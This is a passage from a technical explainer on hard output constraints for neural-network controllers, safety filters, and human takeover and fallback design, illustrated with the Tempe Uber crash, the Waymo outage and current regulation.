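*Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues, 2021) uses softmax for continuous commands. Its network, ConstraintNet, gives each corner of the feasible set a weight and outputs the weighted average of the corners. For the diamond, weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) give the command (0.5, 0.1). The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the average is always in the diamond. The method needs a convex region and a list of its corners,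 which can be very long when there are many commands.

Brosowsky and colleagues tested ConstraintNet in simulation on a controller that follows another car at a two-second gap. At each step, they used a formula to calculate the safe range of accelerations. An unconstrained network crashed in 0.7% of drives. ConstraintNet had no crashes, and neither did the unconstrained network when the researchers clipped its output to the safe range. But clipping made the ride much harsher (1.52 against 0.61 on a measure of discomfort) and the gap less accurate (an error of 4.8 against 1.1). The researchers add that ConstraintNet can still crash in rare cases if another vehicle cuts in very closely, because staying within the limits then no longer guarantees safety.

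### Correction layers

Other designs leave a feasible output alone and correct an infeasible one, as snapping does, but they train the network with the correction in place. HardNet, by Min and Azizan, does this for linear limits with a single formula. If the limits are b_low ≤ Au ≤ b_high, where each row of the matrix A defines a quantity that must stay in a range, the corrected command is

z = u + A⁺[max(0, b_low − Au) − max(0, Au − b_high)],

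where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that need not be square. The formula moves each out-of-range quantity to the edge of its range and keeps the others exactly as they were.

If the two motors' commands may sum to at most 2 and the first command must stay between 0 and 5, HardNet changes the output (3, 1) to (3, −1). It keeps the first command at 3 because that is within its range, and takes the whole correction from the second. Snapping would give (2, 0). HardNet's guarantee requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so there can be no more limited quantities than commands. If the second motor has its own range too, the guarantee no longer applies, because the sum and both individual commands are limited but there are only two commands to adjust.

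Min and Azizan prove that the layer does not reduce what a large enough network can learn, as long as the target respects the limits. The limits can also improve accuracy. In one test, networks learned a curve from 50 points in the middle of its range and then predicted the whole range. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network.

The HardNet paper also simulates a wheeled robot steering past two obstacles. HardNet broke no limits and reached an objective value of 519 (lower is better), compared with 948 for a barrier-function filter behind a simple controller. A network trained with a penalty reached 480 but broke the limits. The comparison with the filter is a little unfair, because the filter only stayed close to a controller designed without accounting for the obstacles, while HardNet was trained to minimise the objective.

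*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction on the number of limits. Its layer takes every combination of limits that contains no more limits than there are commands, and computes a candidate output on the edge of all the limits in that combination. It discards candidates that break any other limit and keeps the one nearest to the network's original output. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 60,459 with 20 limits and 6 commands. *Pinet* (2025) handles convex regions more generally by splitting the region into two simpler ones for which the nearest point is easy to compute.

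### Bisection and curved limits

Bisection needs only a feasible interior point and a way to test whether a command is feasible. The layer repeatedly halves the line between the interior point and the infeasible output, keeping the half that contains the edge of the region. For the output (0.8, 0.4) and the centre of the diamond, it tests (0.4, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.3), which are feasible, and then (0.7, 0.35), which is not. Ten tests locate the edge to within a thousandth of the line's length. The layer returns the last feasible point it found, so the result is feasible even in a non-convex region, though it may not be the nearest feasible point.

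Finding the interior point is the difficult part. *Efficient Bisection Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility* (2025) trains a second network to predict it. Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, object that the predicted point may be infeasible. For solar inverters in a local power network, they derive a formula that provably gives an interior point for every combination of demand and sunlight within a stated range. In a network with 129 nodes, a penalty-trained model's commands were feasible in 69% of cases, and bisection raised this to 100%. The corrected commands were on average 3.7% worse than the optimum, compared with 3.4% when a solver found the nearest feasible command.

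In *Homeomorphic Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Constrained Optimization*, Liang, Chen and Low (2024) deform the feasible region into a ball and then bisect. An invertible network learns the deformation, which must map the ball's centre to a feasible point. The region can be non-convex but can't have holes, and Zhu and colleagues point out that the feasible sets of power networks often have them.

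For smooth curved limits, Min and Azizan developed HardNet++ with Andrea Goertzen and Kaveh Alim in April 2026. It approximates each limit by a straight one at the current point, takes a cautious step towards feasibility and repeats. With J for the slopes of the limits at the current point and r for the amounts by which it breaks them, each step is

u ← u − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r,

where a larger ε makes the steps smaller. Suppose a command x must satisfy x² ≤ 1 and the network outputs 1.5. With ε = 0.3, successive steps give 1.097, 1.0097 and 1.0007. The violation shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

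If the limits are smooth enough and the slopes never vanish while a limit is broken, HardNet++ provably shrinks the violation exponentially, until it is as small as the designer likes. In a test with a simulated wheeled robot, it planned ten steps ahead under 80 limits. After 500 correction steps, the worst violation of the obstacle limit over 100 starting positions was 0.006, compared with 0.045 for a penalty-trained network. Because a small violation can remain, a designer who needs strict feasibility has to aim for slightly tighter limits and check the result.

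*Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (Goertzen, Bae and Azizan, 2026) speeds up HardNet++ by leaving out limits that are far from being broken. On a power grid with 118 nodes, the faster version used about 22 of 372 limits on power flow at each step. It did about as well in 100 steps as the full version did in 500. When the full version stopped after 100 steps, all 200 of its solutions appeared cheaper than the solver's, but only because they broke the limits.

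The screened version processes several inputs together and keeps any limit that matters for at least one of them, so the corrected output for one input can depend on the others in its batch. Results from batched tests may therefore not exactly match the outputs of a machine that computes one command at a time.

| Layer | Limits it handles | Test problem | Limits broken | Time | Time with a solver |
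|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Linear, no more ranges than commands | Optimisation with 100 variables | None | 6.7 ms | 1.2 s |
| CAffNet | Linear, any number | 1,000 optimisations with 5 variables | None | 1.3 s | 25.7 s |
| Bisection with a certified interior point | Any that software can test | 129-node power network | None | 7.1 ms | 159 ms |
| HardNet++ with screening | Smooth, including curved | 118-node power grid | Slightly | 6.1 ms | 11.4 s |

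The times are comparable only within a row. In the bisection row, the solver only corrected the network's output, while in the other rows it solved the whole problem. On CAffNet's test problem, HardNet took under 2 milliseconds, but its outputs slightly violated nearly all the equations because the problem had more limits than HardNet can handle. The 6.1 milliseconds in the last row is the time per case when a graphics card processes 200 cases in one batch, so it doesn't show how long a machine would wait for a single command.

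### A controller that solves no optimisation problem

In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (May 2026), Zhao, Lee and colleagues apply their CAffNet method to barrier functions. The designer normally fixes γ, the number that sets how fast the machine may approach danger. They instead train one network to propose the command and another to choose γ from the machine's state. A version of CAffNet's layer that tries fewer combinations then enforces the barrier condition and the actuator limits, without solving a quadratic program while the machine runs.

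In a simulation of a robot moving among three obstacles, the controller broke no limits. Its departure from a simple controller's commands averaged 226, but varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 95). On the same measure, a conventional barrier-function filter scored 379 with a well-chosen γ and 1,095 with a poor one. The time saved was modest: the test took 11.3 seconds instead of about 14. In a second simulation, the controller kept an aircraft out of forbidden airspace.

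Training with the limits in place also helped the robot reach its goal. A network with a filter added after training got stuck between obstacles more often, because the filter intervened too late. The network trained with the limits had learned to avoid the gap between the obstacles.

The safety proof assumes a valid barrier function and takes the measured state as given. It also assumes that a feasible command always exists, which here depends partly on the second network, because that network can output any γ. For the braking car, a negative γ would require braking harder than 5 m/s², which the car can't do.

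### Is a separate filter still necessary?

Brosowsky and colleagues present built-in limits as an alternative to monitoring a network with a second algorithm. The evidence partly supports this, since networks trained with built-in limits performed better than networks corrected after training. But the guarantee covers only the command that the last layer computes from the state estimate and limits it receives.

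Suppose the braking car is 10.985 metres from the wall at 10.3 m/s, but its sensor overestimates the distance by half a metre. The last layer then allows accelerations up to −0.73 m/s² when the true limit is −3.15 m/s². If the car applies −0.73 m/s², it can no longer stop in time. A separate filter has the same error if it uses the same distance estimate, so it helps here only if it has its own sensor or allows for the error.

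Numerical errors are a stronger reason to keep a filter. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but correction layers often put a command right on the edge of the feasible set, where rounding can push it outside. If two limits are almost parallel, HardNet's formula also divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies rounding errors. Verification tools may miss these errors, since *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* warns that many of them handle rounding incorrectly. A NaN inside the network is an even simpler failure. Squashing, softmax and HardNet's formula normally pass it on, so the network can output NaN even if its last layer is built to enforce the limits. The checks for late and non-finite outputs therefore have to come after the last layer.

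Hardware faults can undo the guarantee, because the last layer usually runs on the same processor as the rest of the network and can't catch a fault that occurs after it has finished. If such a fault flips the bit that stores the output's sign, −5 becomes +5 and full braking becomes acceleration. A range check on a separate processor would catch this, since the car's limit is +3.

The rules may also change after training. HardNet, CAffNet and ConstraintNet take the limits as inputs, so an operator can lower a speed limit without retraining, and the new limit holds as long as the method's conditions are still met. However, the network may perform badly under limits that were not in its training data. Other designs are less flexible because Maruyama's pivot may fall outside the new region, and the interior-point formula of Zhu and colleagues holds only for the range of conditions in its derivation.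 With a separate filter, engineers can update and verify the rules without changing the model.

Zhao and colleagues warn that CAffNet's guarantee does not cover hazards missing from the limits or errors in the model of the machine, and they call for independent validation and monitoring. A built-in layer may be enough if breaking a limit only wastes energy, but if it could injure someone, it is sensible to use both the layer for performance and a check on separate hardware for protection. The check can be much simpler than the layer, because testing a command is easier than finding a feasible one. If both use the same state estimate and limits, with a small tolerance for rounding, a working layer never triggers the check, so any intervention by the check indicates a fault.

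## Handing control to a human operator

Engineers often name a human operator as the last resort when a filter discards an output. Whether this works depends mainly on what the person has to do and how long the machine can wait. An operator choosing a new target for a parked drone has much more time than a driver who has to grab the wheel of a moving car.

### Four jobs for a person

| Job | Time the person needs | Information the person needs | What the machine must do meanwhile |
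|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the missing command | Seconds to minutes | The machine's state and surroundings, and what it can safely do next | Hold a safe state |
| Approve or reject a proposal | Seconds, or longer if there is evidence to check | The proposal, its likely effect, and evidence that doesn't come from the model | Hold a safe state, and cancel the proposal if the situation changes |
| Take over the machine | In a car, about 3 seconds on average to the first deliberate input, then several more to gain proper control | An early alert and a full picture of the situation | Keep itself safe until the person has control |
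| Review interventions afterwards | Hours or days | A record of each raw output, executed command and sensor reading | Nothing, though the same fault can recur before the review |

A human operator can't usefully supply individual actuator commands. In the braking example, the feasible set shrinks so much within a tenth of a second that any value a person picks is based on an outdated set. Operators can instead give instructions that stay valid for longer, such as a new target point for Maruyama's drone or a route around a blocked road, and let the controller compute the commands. The filter should check those commands like any others, because operators make mistakes.

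Judging a proposed command well takes nearly as much understanding as choosing one, even though the answer is only yes or no, and the proposal can expire while the operator thinks. In the earlier example, a car 20 metres from a crossing at 10 m/s had to accelerate at 2.5 m/s² or more to clear the crossing before a lorry arrived. If an operator takes half a second to approve that manoeuvre, the car travels another 5 metres and then needs 4.4 m/s², which exceeds its maximum of 3 m/s². An approval therefore needs an expiry time, and the filter has to check the command again when the approval arrives.

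Reviewing is the only job with no deadline during operation. It can't prevent the first accident, but it can prevent the second.

### The time available

After one step at +3 m/s², the car in the braking example is travelling at 10.3 m/s with 38 centimetres of margin. If it coasts, it uses up that margin in about 0.04 seconds, faster than anyone can respond, and after that even full braking is too late. If a driver takes three seconds to respond, a car at 10 m/s travels 30 metres before the brakes come on and then needs another 10 metres to stop.

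In general, a person who needs T seconds to respond can stop this car only if

d ≥ vT + v²/10

at the moment of the alert, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v the speed.

| Speed | Distance needed, 3-second response | Distance needed, 10-second response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 40 m | 110 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 100 m | 240 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 180 m | 390 m |

Many of these distances are longer than the range at which a car's sensors can reliably detect objects. A handover can work for a limit known in advance, such as the edge of the system's map or a motorway exit. It works much less well for an obstacle that appears suddenly.

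An automatic back-up can keep the car safe even if the driver doesn't respond. Suppose the car is 26 metres from the wall at 10 m/s when the filter discards the model's output. If the car then coasts, the driver has 1.6 seconds to respond. If a back-up instead brakes gently at 2 m/s², the car stops after five seconds, a metre short of the wall, and the driver can take over at any point before then.

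If a machine could run out of safety margin before a slow operator responds, it needs an automatic back-up to control it in the meantime. Nearly every moving machine needs one, because an operator may be distracted, ill or cut off by a network fault and never respond. The back-up must bring the machine to a state in which it can wait safely, as when the rover of Nesti and colleagues stopped until someone gave it permission to continue. An operator alone is enough only if the machine is already in such a state, or if its safety margin lasts far longer than any plausible response time, as with a tank that takes hours to overfill.

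### How long drivers take

Most measurements of human response come from cars that drive themselves under certain conditions but may ask the driver to take over at any time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. The driver may not yet have good control of the car at that point.

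The most widely used average takeover time, 2.72 seconds, comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies. The means it combines range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average was much shorter, 1.14 seconds, in 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. Those drivers were testing the cars and had the job of watching the road, so their times probably don't show how quickly a driver who is reading would take over.

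Liang and colleagues list results from individual experiments, including these:

| Driver and situation | Mean takeover time (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| Young, no other task, dense traffic | 3.52 | 1.17 |
| Young, on the phone, dense traffic | 3.66 | 1.24 |
| Young, reading, light traffic | 3.61 | 1.79 |
| Older, reading, light traffic | 4.33 | 1.84 |
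| Watching a video, visual alert only | 2.42 | 1.09 |
| Watching a video, visual alert plus vibration | 1.88 | 0.80 |

Slow drivers' takeover times matter more than the average. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, with a few drivers taking much longer than the rest. If the times of the older drivers who were reading follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for such data, one in twenty of these drivers needs more than 7.8 seconds and one in a hundred needs more than 10.3. A system that allowed them the average of 4.33 seconds would give close to half of them too little time.

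Researchers disagree about what lengthens a takeover. The experiment behind the first rows of the table found that dense traffic slowed takeovers. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which combined 51 studies, found takeover times about 11% shorter in heavy traffic than in free-flowing traffic, and suggests that traffic keeps drivers alert. It also found takeovers 37% longer after urgent requests, while Liang and colleagues report that urgency generally speeds takeovers up. The studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate any one cause. An engineer predicting how long a particular driver will take should therefore allow a generous margin for error.

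A quick response can also be a poor one. In the 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. This may be partly because drivers rush when they have little time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers took an average of 2.07 seconds to take over when the system allowed them 3 seconds, and 3.47 seconds when it allowed 11.

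Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget, the interval between the request and the moment the system reaches its limit, as

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The buffer gives the driver time to understand the situation and carry out a manoeuvre. Experiments have often used a budget of 7 seconds, but several found it too short, and recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allow a comparison, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. A design based on takeover time alone therefore omits the larger part of the budget.

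Drivers may mistake a takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it if it comes long before anything visible happens, so more lead time isn't always better. The best lead time also depends on speed. One study found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

These figures come from driving studies, mostly in simulators, where participants know that a request is coming. They may not apply to someone supervising a chemical plant or a fleet of drones.

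### Attention and skill

A person who supervises a reliable machine has little to do. In the earlier example of one error in a million commands, the model errs about once every five and a half hours, so its operator might face one problem per shift. Few people can watch closely for hours in case a single event occurs. Investigators call the resulting loss of attention automation complacency.

Researchers still disagree about how strongly automation affects an operator's attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed. These findings offer little reassurance, because a fallback has to work even when the operator is least attentive.

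Staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. The guidance recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

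As the model and its automatic back-up improve, the operator gets less practice, and the few cases that still need an operator are likely to be harder. Regular manual operation and simulated failures can preserve some skill, but they take up time that the automation was supposed to save.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car with an operator in the driver's seat hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

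Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency it withheld braking for one second, a period called "action suppression". During that second the software verified the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert them when the second began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

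If the danger remained after one second and braking within the set limits could still prevent the collision, Uber's car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classes the pedestrian as a vehicle |
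| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The software identifies an emergency and starts the one-second suppression |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, the alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

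Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that they were crossing the road.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of the one-second suppression. When it began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. If the brakes had responded at once, braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the speed at impact to about 8 m/s, or 18 mph. When the suppression ended, the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian.

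The car also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system from Volvo, which Uber's software disabled whenever it was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

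The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the console, where a personal phone lay, and had glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to counter automation complacency. The operator had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

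The operator's response to an earlier alert suggests that the design mattered as much as the person. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that its driving system was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later, close to the average in the takeover studies. In the crash itself, the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert at the start of the suppression would have come too late for a three-second response.

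An alert at the first detection would have been early enough, because three seconds later the car would still have been about 50 metres away, and it needed less than 30 to stop. But a system that alerts its operator to every object it can't classify produces many false alarms, which Uber was trying to avoid. Automatic braking that doesn't wait for the operator is the better solution. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that the car brakes as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the severity of a collision, and made Volvo's system available during automated driving.

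### When many machines need help at once

The Tempe operator had one car to watch, but remote operators often support many, on the assumption that only a few will need help at the same time. That assumption failed for Waymo's robotaxi service in San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. So many requests came in that a backlog built up, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area.

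City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo declined to disclose how many cars it had per remote operator.

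Such a system can collapse quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten operators support 1,000 cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day each car sends a request every two hours, which keeps about four operators busy. During a power cut, each car drives for only five minutes before it needs help again. At 20 answers a minute, each car gets an answer every 50 minutes, so it drives for 5 minutes and then stands still for 45. About 900 cars are therefore standing still at any time.

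Doubling the number of operators would only shorten the wait to 20 minutes, and removing the queue would take about 90 operators. Few companies would keep that many on duty for a rare event. Halving the number of requests wouldn't help much either, since each car would still wait 40 minutes. It is better to prevent a single event from sending most of the fleet to the operators at once.

Waymo's main technical response was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It said it had set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution. Having fewer checks shortens queues but also reduces human scrutiny, and nobody outside the company can easily judge how many bad decisions the checks used to catch.

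The stalled cars were unlikely to hit anything, but a state that is safe for one car can be dangerous when hundreds of cars are in it or when an ambulance is behind. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator might have to move them in a particular order. Remote assistance that treats each car separately handles this badly. A back-up that waits for a person therefore needs a plan for a long wait, such as pulling out of the traffic lane while the car still can.

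The same pattern could occur in larger emergencies, when less infrastructure is working. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should now require some proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

### What the operator needs to see

When a filter discards an output, the operator has to learn several things quickly:

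- that the filter has intervened, and which check the output failed;
- what the model proposed;
- what the machine is doing instead;
- how long it can safely go on doing that;
- what the operator is supposed to do, and what happens if nobody responds.

The time limit is easy to forget. "Back-up active" could mean that a car is safely parked or that it will run out of road in four seconds.

The raw output often helps the operator identify the fault. In the earlier drone example, an operator who sees only the snapped target of 6 metres will probably approve it, but one who also sees the raw output of 600 metres will suspect the sensors and reject the next few proposals as well. The display should also include a measurement that the model didn't produce, such as a camera image or a reading from a separate distance sensor, so that the operator can check the model's output against independent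 information.

Giving an operator too much information is as bad as giving too little. In the race-car crash described earlier, the decisive NaN was on the monitors, among some 1,500 other values. Alerts should be limited too. At 50 commands a second, a filter that intervenes in 1% of steps does so every two seconds on average, and an operator who hears an alarm each time will soon ignore it. CISA lists mistaken alarms among the risks of AI in industrial control because they distract operators and lead to further errors. A sensible design sounds an alarm only when someone has to act, and logs other interventions for later review.

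### The rules

In guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They also warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices them, so they suggest building in points at which the system calls on a person, triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the machine's state. They call for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and advise setting in advance the level of performance that triggers the return. They also say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. The guidance is voluntary and leaves each operator to work out whether a person can respond in time.

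Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, avoid over-relying on them, override their output and stop them "in a safe state". A stop button that cuts power to a drone in flight would not meet the last requirement. The article specifies neither response times nor what should happen if the person reacts too late.

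Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
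| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most of the standards are still unpublished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one, on quality management, as published.

The same regulation exempted machinery, which includes many industrial robots, from direct application of most of the high-risk rules. Cars and aircraft were already exempt. The European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for AI to the separate law on machinery. Article 14 therefore shows what lawmakers expect of human oversight, but it doesn't directly bind the manufacturers of many machines that need an output filter.

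The regulation also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A learned filter meant to prevent injuries easily fits the definition. A model that only optimises pump speeds may fall outside it if its failure would not endanger anyone.

Rules for road vehicles, which come mainly from the United Nations, are more concrete about the handover. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, the system asks the driver to take over by issuing a "transition demand", and it must keep driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the demand, or immediately if there is a severe failure. This provides the automatic control needed in the braking example, and ten seconds is enough for all but the slowest drivers in the studies above.

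In June 2026 the same UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A car with nobody at the wheel can't send a transition demand to a driver, so its manufacturer has to show that the automatic fallback is safe by itself, including while the car waits for remote help, which may take much longer than planned.

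## What a filter hides about the model, and how to keep it

An infeasible command may be part of a useful strategy that the network has learned, and a filter that removes the command also removes the strategy. Maruyama's 2018 paper raises this objection to both discarding and snapping. Its example is a drone network that places the target point far outside the room to make the drone fly faster, then moves the target back before the drone reaches the wall.

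### Testing the drone example

Suppose the drone's flight controller sets its speed, in metres per second, to half its distance to the target, in metres. The drone starts at one end of the 6-metre room and has to stop 5 metres along. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the time it needs to speed up is short enough to ignore.

The network puts the target at 12 metres, so the drone sets off at 6 m/s. After 0.6 seconds it has covered nearly 3 metres and is flying at 4.5 m/s. The network then moves the target back over the next 0.9 seconds, and the drone brakes to a stop at 5 metres, 1.5 seconds after setting off. If a filter moves every target outside the room to the nearest point inside it, the furthest target is at 6 metres. The drone then sets off at 3 m/s, slows to 0.5 m/s near its destination and takes 3.6 seconds for the same trip.

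The filter more than doubled the flight time without preventing any danger. Like the braking car, the drone can stop before the wall as long as it is at least v²/10 away. With the target held at 12 metres, the drone can still stop until it is 4.65 metres along, and the network began to pull the target back long before that. A filter that limited the drone's position and speed would have passed all of the network's targets. The loss in Maruyama's example therefore comes from limiting the target rather than the drone, which is what must stay in the room.

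One advantage of limiting the target to the room is that the drone stays safe if the network crashes, because it flies to the target and stops. If the network crashes with the target at 12 metres, the drone hits the wall at 3 m/s after 1.4 seconds unless something else intervenes. A filter on the drone's state must keep running and needs data on how well the drone brakes, while a limit on the target needs only the room's dimensions.

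The objection still partly applies to a filter that limits the right quantity. Stopping the command is usually correct, but the command is also evidence about the model, and both training and operation suffer if it isn't recorded.

### Different outputs, same result

Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks together. The model outputs commands, and the critic estimates the total reward that will follow each command. Training then changes the model's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate fastest, called the gradient.

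Snapping can remove part of this gradient. Take the two motors whose commands may sum to at most 2. For a raw output (u₁, u₂) beyond the limit, the executed command is

z₁ = 1 + (u₁ − u₂)/2 and z₂ = 1 − (u₁ − u₂)/2.

These formulas use only the difference between the two outputs, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the result. For example, (3, 1) and (4, 2) both become (2, 0). The machine then moves the same way and earns the same reward, so the gradient in the direction (1, 1) is zero. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

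Suppose the best command is (1, 0) and the reward is −(z₁ − 1)² − z₂². A model that outputs (3, 1) gets a reward of −1 after filtering. Training can raise the reward by shifting some of the command from the first motor to the second, until the model outputs (2.5, 1.5), which the filter turns into (1.5, 0.5) for a reward of −0.5. Training stops there because reaching (1, 0) would require lowering the sum of the outputs from 4 to 1, and lowering it slightly has no effect on the reward. The model's output is still infeasible, and the executed command is worse than the best feasible one.

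Where several limits meet at a corner, the filter hides changes to the model's output in more directions. With two motors, it can map a whole wedge of outputs to the same corner, so small changes inside that wedge don't affect the command. A fixed back-up controller hides even more, since in any given state it replaces every infeasible output with the same command.

### Is the filter part of the world or part of the model?

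Engineers can train a model behind a filter in two ways. They can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the critic learns to evaluate each raw output by its results. Or they can treat it as part of the model, so that the critic evaluates executed commands and the training algorithm calculates how those commands depend on the raw outputs.

Markgraf and colleagues (journal version 2026) prove that the best achievable reward is the same either way. For methods that choose commands partly at random and use a critic that rates only states, even the training steps are identical.

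The two arrangements differ for models that always output the same command in the same state. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would be exactly flat in the direction (1, 1), but a real critic's errors often leave some slope. With the filter in the model, the slope in that direction is always zero because it follows from the filter's own formula.

Markgraf and colleagues compared the arrangements on four simulated tasks, training each version seven times. The table gives the mean reward for models without randomness, and values nearer zero are better. The remedies are various penalties for infeasible outputs.

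| Task | Filter in environment | With best remedy | Filter in model | With best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Steadying a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Steering around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Running a battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the model was clearly worse than putting it in the environment on three tasks. With one, it matched or beat the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. The last column somewhat favors the filter in the model, because it shows the best of eight variants, while the remedy column for a filter in the environment shows the best of four. Results also varied a lot between runs.

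Treating the filter as part of the environment is simpler, but it can fail badly too. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models this way to balance a pole on a simulated cart, and 4 of 10 runs never learned the task. Those four scored between 8 and 32, and the others about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the range of possible commands to a single command. The critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run, so the model had almost no gradient to follow.

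In an apparently contrary result, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering need not reduce long-run performance. A model that trains with the filter in the environment and later runs behind the same filter can do as well as the best safe model. In the paper's simulated tests, the filtered models broke no limits during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

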